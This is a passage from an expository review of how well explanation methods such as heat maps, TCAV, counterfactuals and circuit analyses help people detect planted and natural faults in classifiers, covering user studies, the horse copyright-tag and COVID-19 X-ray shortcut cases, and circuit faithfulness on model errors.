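The auditing agent in AuditBench sometimes had the right evidence from its tools and failed to use it. The same can happen to a person with a heat map. If the engineer with the knee X-rays gets a map that highlights the hospital's tag, she still has to notice the tag, work out that the network relies on it, and keep the network from being used in the hospital. Comparing the map with a mask doesn't test any of these steps, so researchers have to test them with people.

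### Fifty-four quality testers

Adebayo and colleagues included such a test in their 2020 study. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the network was ready for sale. They then picked one of four reasons for their rating or wrote their own.

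The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and the study had five conditions:

- a normal network;
- a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights;
- a network trained on random labels;
- a network trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles;
- the normal network again, but with breeds it had never seen.

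These are the median ratings for three of the conditions, with the means in brackets where the study gives them:

| Method | Normal | Planted backgrounds | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) | 2 (1.31) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) | 1 (1.94) |

One of these pairs is impossible. If the median is 2, at least half the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean must be at least 1.5, not 1.31. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in the last column may be swapped.

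Participants firmly rejected the network when it had a reset layer, when it was trained on random labels, and when it was shown unfamiliar breeds. They did so mostly because of wrong predictions, which they could spot after reading a short guide to the ten breeds. The study presents the random-label network as a test of mislabelled training examples, but all of its training labels were random, compared with 10% in the bird-and-dog experiment. A network trained with only a few wrong labels would have been much harder to reject by its predictions.

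A conference reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper objected that participants could choose only one reason. Someone who noticed both a wrong label and a strange map would probably choose the label because it is more obvious. The reviewer suggested allowing several reasons or showing only correct predictions.

The condition with planted backgrounds comes close to the second suggestion. Its test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the network presumably got most of them right. But with the gradient and SmoothGrad, the mean rating was 1.5 and 1.8 points lower than for the normal network, and with each of the three methods most participants said the map had not highlighted what they expected. A drop of this size suggests that two of the three methods did help, although, as Adebayo and colleagues stress, some people still recommended this network and participants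 did not reject it as clearly as they rejected the others.

Every group saw heat maps, so the pictures themselves may have raised suspicion, since a beagle cut out and pasted in front of a canyon looks odd. But people who saw Integrated Gradients rated the faulty network slightly higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain if the pictures alone were responsible.

Adebayo and colleagues also warn that people may rely on predictions this way only when the images show dogs. Most people can tell a pug from a Saint Bernard, but an engineer who can't grade arthritis from an X-ray might pay more attention to the maps, though she would also know less about which areas a good map should highlight.

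### Told or not told

Another reviewer complained that the 2020 study hardly discussed what participants knew beforehand. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues varied this by randomly assigning 200 people to two groups and telling only one group that the network might rely on spurious signals. The task was again to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of training images, or, as a control, only the predictions.

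The paper describes the participants as practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field. These are the median ratings, where a dagger marks a statistically significant result, apparently in comparison with the control:

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
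| SmoothGrad | 4† | 4† | 3† | 3 |
| TCAV | 4† | 3 | 3† | 2† |
| Training-point ranking | 3† | 3 | 3† | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective when participants had not been warned, and that only TCAV led warned participants to reject the faulty network. TCAV may have had an advantage because it can attach a name to the signal, while people viewing a heat map have to work out what the bright area means.

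In the table, all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating for the faulty network from 4 to 3 among people who had not heard about spurious signals. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the normal network stayed at 4, so these explanations seem to have made people more doubtful about the faulty network, but not enough to reject it. Training-point ranking lowered both ratings equally, which doesn't help in telling the two networks apart.

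TCAV's success is also less clear than it looks. The warning lowered its median rating by one point for both the faulty network (3 to 2) and the normal one (4 to 3), so the gap between them stayed the same. People who expect a fault may simply give lower ratings, and with TCAV this was enough to move the faulty network's median below the middle of the scale.

### What a median rating leaves out

Medians are a reasonable summary for a five-point scale, because the step from 1 to 2 may not mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. But a median of 3 can describe very different groups. Five people who all choose 3 have the same median as five who choose 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. In the second group, two people are sure that the network shouldn't be sold, and in a real company one such person might be enough to stop the sale. The share of participants who chose 1 or 2 would be more informative here.

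Medians can also make small changes look large. If 13 of 25 people choose 4 and the other 12 choose 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. Equal medians can hide a difference, too. In the group that was not warned, SmoothGrad and the control have the same median for the normal network, yet the table marks a significant difference between them.

A more basic problem is that a rating doesn't show what the participant has understood. Someone can reject a faulty network just because a map looks messy, or find the fault and recommend the network anyway. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found that people considered a model fit for use even though they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore stopped asking about deployment and asked which features the model used.

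### Two invented animals

For this they needed pictures that nobody had prior knowledge of, so they used a dataset that *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) had introduced. It shows two invented animals built from eight blocks. In a "Peeky", one pair of legs is moved inwards, and in a "Stretchy" it is moved outwards. When the legs are in a narrow middle range of positions, they don't reveal the class, but the colour gives a clue, because Stretchies are then more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also varies with the legs but adds no information in this range. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

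Sixt and colleagues trained a network that reached 96.7% accuracy, then changed one attribute at a time to see what it relied on. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changes to colour and shape shifted the network's score in a consistent direction, while the effect of the background was random.

In the main study, 240 people recruited online saw one of three displays:

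- The simple baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.
- Counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer.
- Automatically discovered concepts appeared as rows of example pictures with highlighted regions.

The counterfactuals were possible because the network is invertible. It turns a picture $x$ into features $\varphi(x)$ and computes its score as $w^{\top}\varphi(x)+b$. Moving the features along $w$ and running the network backwards gives a new picture

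$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\bigl(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\bigr)$$

whose score differs from the original by exactly $\alpha\,w^{\top}w$.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. They also earned a bonus for each correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would yield 50%:

| Attribute | Relevant? | Picture grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
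|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | no | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | no | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people find the colour bias, which is the closest thing in this study to a hidden fault. But they also caused false alarms, because the background in the generated pictures changed very slightly along with the relevant attributes. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 wrongly concluded that the background mattered to the network.

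People shown the concepts did worse than the 40% they would have got by answering "irrelevant" to all five questions, so the display seems to have misled them and not just confused them. Their written answers suggest this happened because many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, while the highlighted region usually contained the whole animal. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. Ordinary heat maps have the same limitation, though Sixt and colleagues didn't test them.

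Participants' ideas about evidence also mattered. Some reasoned that colour couldn't be relevant because both classes contained blue animals, and most of these participants missed the bias. Others understood that a feature can make an answer more likely without deciding it. An engineer looking for a hospital tag that appears in only some of the positive X-rays needs to reason in the second way.

The grid's 93% for shape may be partly luck. The grid shows which attributes correlate with the network's output, and shape correlates with leg position in the data, so round blocks would collect at the Stretchy end even if the network ignored shape. A second network that ignored shape would have tested this.

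The researchers also removed 48 of the 240 participants because their written answers showed serious misunderstandings or copying. Nine of them had seen the grid, 18 the counterfactuals and 21 the concepts. If the explanations caused some of the misunderstandings, removing these participants made the explanations look more helpful than they were. Participants were also given a list of five attributes to judge, so even the 84.5% result doesn't show that they could have found the attributes on their own.

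### Heat maps against similar training pictures

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people decide if a single prediction is right. Its 320 lay participants saw a picture, the label from a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and answered yes or no. Most also saw one of four displays. Two were heat maps, from Grad-CAM and from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the small area that produces the highest score for the class. The third was a map of the most eye-catching object, drawn by a program that had no access to the classifier. The fourth showed the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class.

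Each participant answered 30 test questions, either about ImageNet pictures or about 120 breeds of dog. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| EP | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map drawn without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

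On ImageNet, the training pictures were significantly better than Grad-CAM. The three kinds of map did not differ significantly from one another, so a map that contained no information about the network was about as useful as one that did. On the dog pictures, EP and the training pictures made people significantly worse at the task. The participants often couldn't distinguish similar breeds, and an explanation tended to make them accept the network's answer.

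All of these numbers depend on the unusual mix of pictures. A third were ordinary pictures the network had classified correctly, a third were ordinary pictures it had misclassified, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to cause a mistake. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dogs.

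Nguyen and colleagues therefore also weighted the results for ordinary pictures by how common easy and hard cases are in practice. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence with no human involved was 80.8% accurate. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. The map drawn without the classifier also helped, so part of the gain may come from drawing attention to the main object. For dogs, the automatic rule reached 81.1%. People shown heat maps did worse than that, and people shown similar training pictures did slightly better, at 82.9%.

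The researchers then compared people's accuracy with three common scores for how well a heat map covers the labelled object. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07, so a map that scored well was hardly more likely to lead to a correct decision. This is direct evidence that a map that marks the right place doesn't necessarily help a person, although the right place here was the labelled object, not a planted fault.

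Eleven machine-learning experts also did the ImageNet task. The six shown similar training pictures averaged 76.7%, and the five shown Grad-CAM heat maps averaged 68.0%. This is too few people for a firm conclusion, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes heat maps more useful. The task also differs from debugging, because recognising that a label is wrong doesn't reveal why the network got it wrong.

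### Where explanations did help

The husky experiment is still the best-known case in which people named a planted fault more often after seeing explanations. Outside image classification, Nguyen and colleagues list several studies in which highlighted features improved people's decisions, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting fake reviews, and predicting the risk of low blood oxygen during medical care. One of the studies they cite found that explanations mainly made people more willing to accept the computer's answer, whether it was right or wrong. This makes people more accurate when the computer is usually right, but someone looking for a fault needs to notice when it is wrong.

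Explanations might also help simply because people look more carefully when there is more to look at. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that controls for this by giving one group uninformative explanations. After a short training phase, participants predicted a classifier's answers on new pictures. Those given uninformative explanations did worse than those given no explanations, so extra attention alone didn't help. A company that uses a poor explanation method may therefore be worse off than one that uses none.

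Other recent designs separate the quality of the model from that of the explanation. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby et al., 2025) divided lay participants into eight groups. The groups used either an accurate or an inaccurate model, with different combinations of concept explanations, heat maps and the option to correct the model's concepts. Including an inaccurate model lets researchers check whether people reject bad advice or follow explanations even when the advice is bad.

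Some studies let people act on what they find. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six computer science students marked the concepts they considered spurious in models that make their predictions from concepts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) shows people pairs of original and altered pictures and has them decide whether to add the altered one to the training data. Most of its experiments, however, replace the person with a second network trained on data without the spurious signal. This "oracle teacher" always has the information the engineer is trying to find. The paper also includes a teacher that decides at random, to show how much of the improvement comes from simply adding pictures. In both designs the method presents the candidates, so the person has to recognise a fault but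 doesn't have to think of it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring only the final result. A developer sees the explanations and produces a repaired model $a$, and the value of the explanations depends on that model's accuracy on new examples:

$$u(a,s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{a(x)=y\}\bigr]$$

Here $s$ stands for the correct labels $y$ of the new examples $x$. The measure covers every step from noticing the fault to repairing it, so a developer who gives a model a low rating but can't improve it gets no credit. It works only if the spurious signal doesn't predict the label in the new examples. Otherwise, a developer who removes the network's reliance on the hospital's tag may lower its accuracy, and an explanation that led her to the fault would count as harmful.

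## Faults that nobody planted

Outside the laboratory, developers don't know a model's faults in advance and must find them before they can repair them. Researchers have found faults in models that no one had tampered with, and they often call such a model a "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the original Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the questioner's face. The cases differ in what first made someone suspicious, how much the explanation contributed, and how the researchers confirmed the fault.

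### A tag on pictures of horses

The best-documented case also involves horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that was for years a standard benchmark for image classifiers. One was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across the picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Both were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the object above those without it. The network was much better overall, with a mean of 72.12% against 59.99%, but the two were almost level on horses, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

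Bach and colleagues wanted to know whether similar scores meant similar reasons. They drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the classifier's output $f(x)$ among the pixels so that the shares $R_p$ add up to it:

$$f(x)=\sum_p R_p$$

The network's heat maps marked the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the bottom left corner, where some of the pictures had a small copyright tag. The heat maps raised the suspicion here, and having two sets to compare helped.

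Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, and all the tagged ones come from one horse-themed image site. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier called the car a horse. It also recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses in the test set than of the untagged ones.

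These edits would confirm a planted artifact equally well, and they don't depend on the heat map being right. That matters because a variant of LRP was among the methods whose maps barely changed when the model's weights were scrambled.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a simpler way to find the tag, which was to compare the two classifiers' scores class by class. This pointed to birds, dogs and sheep, where the scores differ most, but not to horses. The tag went unnoticed for almost a decade, which they take as clear evidence that observation alone doesn't work. That conclusion seems too strong, because nobody had been looking for tags, and a person who looked through the horse pictures for oddities might well have noticed text on one in five.

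### A fault that the heat maps had already shown

Reading heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues built SpRAy, the clustering method that Delzer and Bender later used, to do part of the work:

1. Draw a heat map for every picture of a class and shrink it to 20 by 20 values.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. Let $W_{ij}=1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each map's number of links.
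3. Compute the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$ (in practice, a normalised version). The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups overlap a little, so the user looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
4. Inspect the groups.

The method found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse class: horses with riders, tags on portrait images, tags on landscape images, and the wooden hurdles used in show jumping. Bach and colleagues had reported the tag four years earlier, so this tested the method on a known fault.

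The newly discovered fault was in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model of the two. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane photographs, this usually produces plain blue strips. The eigenvalues for aeroplanes had unusually large jumps, and one small group of heat maps showed that the network was using the strips at the top and bottom. The researchers had previously checked heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this.

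To confirm the fault, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways, for instance by cropping them, mirroring their edges, or filling the strips with random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of aeroplane pictures, and noise lowered it most. Adding plain strips of a suitable colour to pictures of other things raised their aeroplane score, and strips at the top and bottom raised it more than strips at the sides. However, the network didn't rely mainly on the strips and would recognise most aeroplanes without them.

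This is a rare documented case of people looking at heat maps that contained evidence of a fault and missing it. They saw it only after a program had sorted the maps into groups. Even then, somebody had to decide that blue strips were a fault, since another group of aeroplane pictures simply had a lot of blue sky.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the researchers suspected a fault before they had drawn any heat maps, whereas in the horse case a heat map came first. Several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately, but their training data combined positive images from one source with negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly.

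DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way on two datasets. The first had 408 positive X-rays, collected mostly from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. A network trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did much worse on the first, even though the second dataset's positive and negative images came from more similar sources.

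A drop like this can have innocent causes, and the researchers checked some of them. Simpler models generalised no better. Counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it didn't help either, which makes it less likely that the drop was merely due to different definitions of "positive" in the two datasets.

DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to explain the predictions. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, as they should, but they often marked the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to show left and right, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. The team also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added and removed the letters and altered the borders.

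To confirm the role of the letters, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Most deletion tests lack this control. The researchers also moved the collarbone region to the top of the image, imitating a difference in how the patients were positioned, and the predicted odds went up.

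The drop in performance had shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify it. But the drop understates the problem, because patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in both datasets, so a network could use it and still do well on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease. Testing a network at a second hospital would miss any shortcut that the two hospitals share.

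Some shortcuts in these images have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers, called "detectives", that each respond to a single property of an image. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both available as shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, but three datasets curated by medical professionals passed the check. The check examines the data, not the trained model, and covers only properties that have a detective.

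### Hip fractures and scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a fault without heat maps. They had 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. When they grouped the images by the features that a pre-trained network extracts, the groups corresponded to the scanners. From the same features, they could predict the scanner model perfectly (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 1.00), whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), and fractures (0.78). This raised the question of whether the fracture model was detecting fractures at all. A model given no images, only hospital data such as the scanner and the department, predicted fractures better (0.89).

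The researchers couldn't easily erase the scanner's traces from an image, so they changed which images they tested the model on. They matched each of the 207 test images showing a fracture with the fracture-free image that had the most similar patient and hospital data. If the model recognises fractures, this change should make little difference to its performance.

| Test images matched by | AUC for fractures |
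|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient data, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient data and hospital data | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model performed no better than chance. A developer who matched only on age and sex, as some studies do, would have missed the problem. The method requires records of every relevant variable, and it shows that the model relies on these variables together but not how much each one contributes.

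The model's design probably made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and trained the final classifier on only ten summary numbers per image, so little information about a thin crack in a bone can have survived. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the first ten summary numbers. When they ran the same check on a different model, which used larger images cropped to the hip joint, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables for matching.

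### A search across ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched systematically for spurious signals in ImageNet, whereas the studies above each started from a particular worry about a particular model. Their method uses a version of principal component analysis to split what a classifier has learned about a class into components, then visualises each component so that people can recognise the spurious ones. This avoids the laborious pixel-by-pixel labelling that earlier searches needed.

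Their confirmation test resembles the one with the horse tag on a car. A feature counts as harmful if it alone triggers the class in a picture without the object. They collected such pictures in a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, which anyone can use to measure how much another ImageNet classifier relies on the same features. They also offer a repair that needs no new labels or retraining.

The explanation has a larger role here than in the medical cases, because no earlier failure had shown where to look. But the criterion is demanding, and it could exclude a feature that causes errors only by changing which of two likely classes the model picks, as the blue strips presumably did for aeroplanes.

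### How they differ from planted faults

The table sets four of these faults beside the hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted in 2022:

| Fault | Visibility | Frequency | Strength | Overlap with legitimate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hospital tag | Clear | Training images of one class | Changes over 85% of predictions | None |
| Copyright tag on horses | Small but readable | About 20% of horse pictures | Decides the answer in the published examples | None |
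| Blue strips on aeroplanes | Easily mistaken for sky | Pictures with padding and a plain background | Shifts the score | Blends into real sky |
| Source of COVID-19 X-rays | Letters clear, positioning hard to see | Every image | Half of performance lost on outside data | Partial: positioning also moves the lungs |
| Scanner and patient data for hips | Mostly invisible | Every image | AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.52 | Spread over the whole image |

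The horse tag closely resembles a planted artifact, which may be why it became the standard example. It is a compact mark in a corner that a heat map can highlight, and anyone who sees it knows it has nothing to do with horses. Its main difference from the planted tag is that only a fifth of the horse pictures have it, so a user could easily inspect several heat maps without seeing it.

The hip model is the least like the planted designs. Its fault is closer to the blur that none of Adebayo and colleagues' heat maps marked reliably, and age and a recent fall are legitimate grounds for suspecting a fracture. The model's use of them is a problem mainly because a radiologist who already knows them will treat its answer as independent evidence.

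Real faults can be as obvious as planted ones in some respects. The X-ray source predicts the COVID-19 label perfectly, as Zhou and colleagues' watermark did for random labels, and the horse tag was much more common in training than the patch backdoors in Casper and colleagues' benchmark. The planted designs mostly lack faults mixed with good evidence.

### Why no success rate follows

Such cases alone don't show how reliably explanation methods find faults, because a detection rate also depends on the misses. Researchers usually can't confirm misses in natural data. The blue strips count as a miss only because another analysis of the same maps found them. Researchers who inspect a hundred heat maps and notice nothing also rarely write a paper about it. Five published discoveries would mean a detection rate of 50% if the method had missed five other faults and 5% if it had missed 95.

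Faults are evidently common in published models, but the presence of a fault doesn't show that an explanation method found it. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, list several faults from medicine, including models that predicted the response to chemotherapy from memorised patient anatomy and survival models that picked up on patterns of the medical centre. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few usable models. Casper and colleagues were addressing how often explanations lead to faults when they remarked in 2023 that the tools had identified comparatively few unknown bugs.

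Two recent studies are partial counterexamples. Schirris and colleagues found that a cancer model often gives healthy glands a high risk score, contrary to the accepted account of how it works. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, traced some of a language model's wrong answers to particular computations. But Schirris and colleagues noticed the problem by watching the model's score, with a heat map as support, and Zhang, Geng and colleagues already knew which answers were wrong. The remark still seems fair for faults that an explanation revealed on its own.

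### Circuits and a model's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to explain how it performs a task. To test a circuit, researchers disable the rest of the network, for example by replacing its activations with their averages, and check whether the circuit still behaves like the whole network. They usually report an average over many inputs, most of which the model gets right, but someone looking for a bug cares about the inputs it gets wrong.

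The study therefore measures agreement separately. Let $\hat y_M$ be the model's answer, $\hat y_C$ the circuit's and $y$ the correct one:

$$A_{\text{ok}}=P(\hat y_C=\hat y_M \mid \hat y_M=y),\qquad A_{\text{err}}=P(\hat y_C=\hat y_M \mid \hat y_M\neq y)$$

To score on $A_{\text{err}}$, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model.

There were three families of tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a bone to" and has to prefer "Anna" to "Tom". It chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. In the docstring task, a four-layer model picks from 14 candidates the next argument name in a Python function's description. It was wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. The third family, from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, consisted of science questions and subtraction for models of up to 8 billion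 parameters.

Earlier researchers had worked out some of the circuits by hand. Automated methods produced the others: ACDC removes connections whose loss changes the output little, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the agreement in per cent when averages replace the disabled activations. (The docstring figures for ACDC are for the larger of two circuits.)

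| Circuit | IOI: model right | IOI: model wrong | Docstring: model right | Docstring: model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.5 | 15.2 | 77.1 | 35.8 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 67.7 | 53.3 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | not tested | not tested |

IOI has only two possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's mistake gives the correct name. The handmade circuit was right on 85% of the model's mistakes, which makes it better at the task than the model it is meant to explain. It scored 0.956 on a standard average measure of faithfulness, where 1 means it matches the full model.

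For IOI, all three automated methods searched for circuits that matched the model's full output, including its mistakes. Mistakes are rare in IOI, which might explain why the circuits reproduce them poorly. But in a search on science questions, one model's mistakes made up 38% of the examples, and a circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving mistakes half of the weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on IOI errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

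Part of the gap arises simply because models often err when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can then change the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers chosen by equal margins. In one setting with science questions, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong ones, so the gap disappeared. The gap remained in every IOI configuration in the main comparison and in most of the docstring ones.

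They then searched for what the handmade IOI circuit leaves out. Adding 63 attention outputs at particular word positions raised the circuit's agreement with the model on 225 new errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered it by 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. Random additions of a similar kind reached 41.3% at most. Many of the 137 errors on which the circuit newly agreed with the model depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the added parts' input at the object's position with the input for "snack", 107 of the answers became correct. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, so this is a small, unplanted spurious signal inside a language model.

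This result is a warning for debugging because a circuit can pass the usual validation test by describing the normal case well, yet omit the computation that causes the fault. Zhang and colleagues reasonably regard reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient, since in some of their attempts, simply shifting the output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many mistakes.

### Explanations as hypotheses

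Schirris and colleagues would say that a heat map is a measurement, not an explanation. They use "explanation" to mean a hypothesis in words about what the model does, which can be used to predict its output on new inputs. It should be open to criticism, hard to vary without losing its predictive power, and independent of the authority of whoever proposed it. "This classifier uses the copyright tag to recognise horses" qualifies. It predicts that adding the tag to a picture of a sports car will make the classifier label it a horse, and it would have failed if the classifier had still labelled the picture a car.

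They applied this to a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue. From earlier analyses they took an explanation with several claims, then moved the model's small field of view across a slide so that a particular feature gradually came into it. Three claims were at stake:

- Healthy, well-organised tissue should lower the risk score. The score rose as normal glands came into view, and the researchers often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere.
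- Immune cells should lower it. In the example they raised it, while in many other places they went with low scores.
- Tumour cells among fat cells should raise it. They did so consistently, in one case from 6 to 11.

One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but it doesn't show how often the claim fails. The test also shares a weakness with deletion. When glands enter the field of view on one side, other tissue leaves it on the other, and that loss could have changed the score.

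To compare whole explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, describe 132 patches of tissue. GPT-4o then used the description and an explanation to predict whether the cancer model would give each patch a high or low score. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.55 with an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels, 0.62 with a crude explanation that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, and 0.38 with the reverse of the crude explanation. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the AUC was 0.77 with the crude explanation and 0.11 with its reverse.

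The detailed explanation scored no better than the crude one, at 0.62 on all patches and 0.79 on the extreme ones. This measure can therefore detect an irrelevant or backwards explanation, but it couldn't distinguish the crude explanation from the detailed one. The detailed explanation got these scores even though the moving field of view had contradicted two of its claims.

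## What a more realistic benchmark needs

A benchmark that reports a success rate still has to plant faults, because nobody can count how many unplanted faults a method misses. How well the rate generalizes to other faults depends on how the experimenters plant the faults and what else they include in the test.

### What a pass or a failure implies

Zhou and colleagues defend planted faults as unit tests, which programmers use to check one part of a program at a time. A program that fails its unit tests needs work, though it may still crash after passing them. Zhou and colleagues likewise ask only for necessary conditions, such as that a feature the model ignores should get no attribution. Kim and colleagues say in their conference slides that a method that fails on letters and boxes will be less effective on real tasks.

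Failing an easy test is stronger evidence about an explanation method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explanation methods are useful on real faults, and that 95% of the useful methods and 80% of the useless ones pass the test. A pass then raises the chance that a method is useful from 50% to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. A pass would be much stronger evidence on a harder test that only 20% of the useless methods could pass.

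The argument assumes that real tasks are harder for the method in every relevant way. This assumption is usually plausible, since real images contain more objects and noise, but a method designed for photographs might fail on drawn shapes for reasons that don't apply to photographs.

### Failures that mislead

A failure also counts against a method only if the answer key is right. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that nobody can guarantee that a model has learned what its dataset was meant to teach. Zhou and colleagues raised the same objection to the bird-and-dog test. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks didn't necessarily use the important features of synthetic datasets.

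The choice of task can also make a failure misleading, as Yona and Greenfeld argue about the scrambled-weights test.

One way to know the correct explanation for certain is to explain a transparent model. In a linear model, each term's contribution is known exactly, so any error must come from the explanation. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* describes two drawbacks of this approach: researchers developed explanation methods for models that are not transparent, and each class of transparent model needs its own definition of a correct score.

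### Verified reliance

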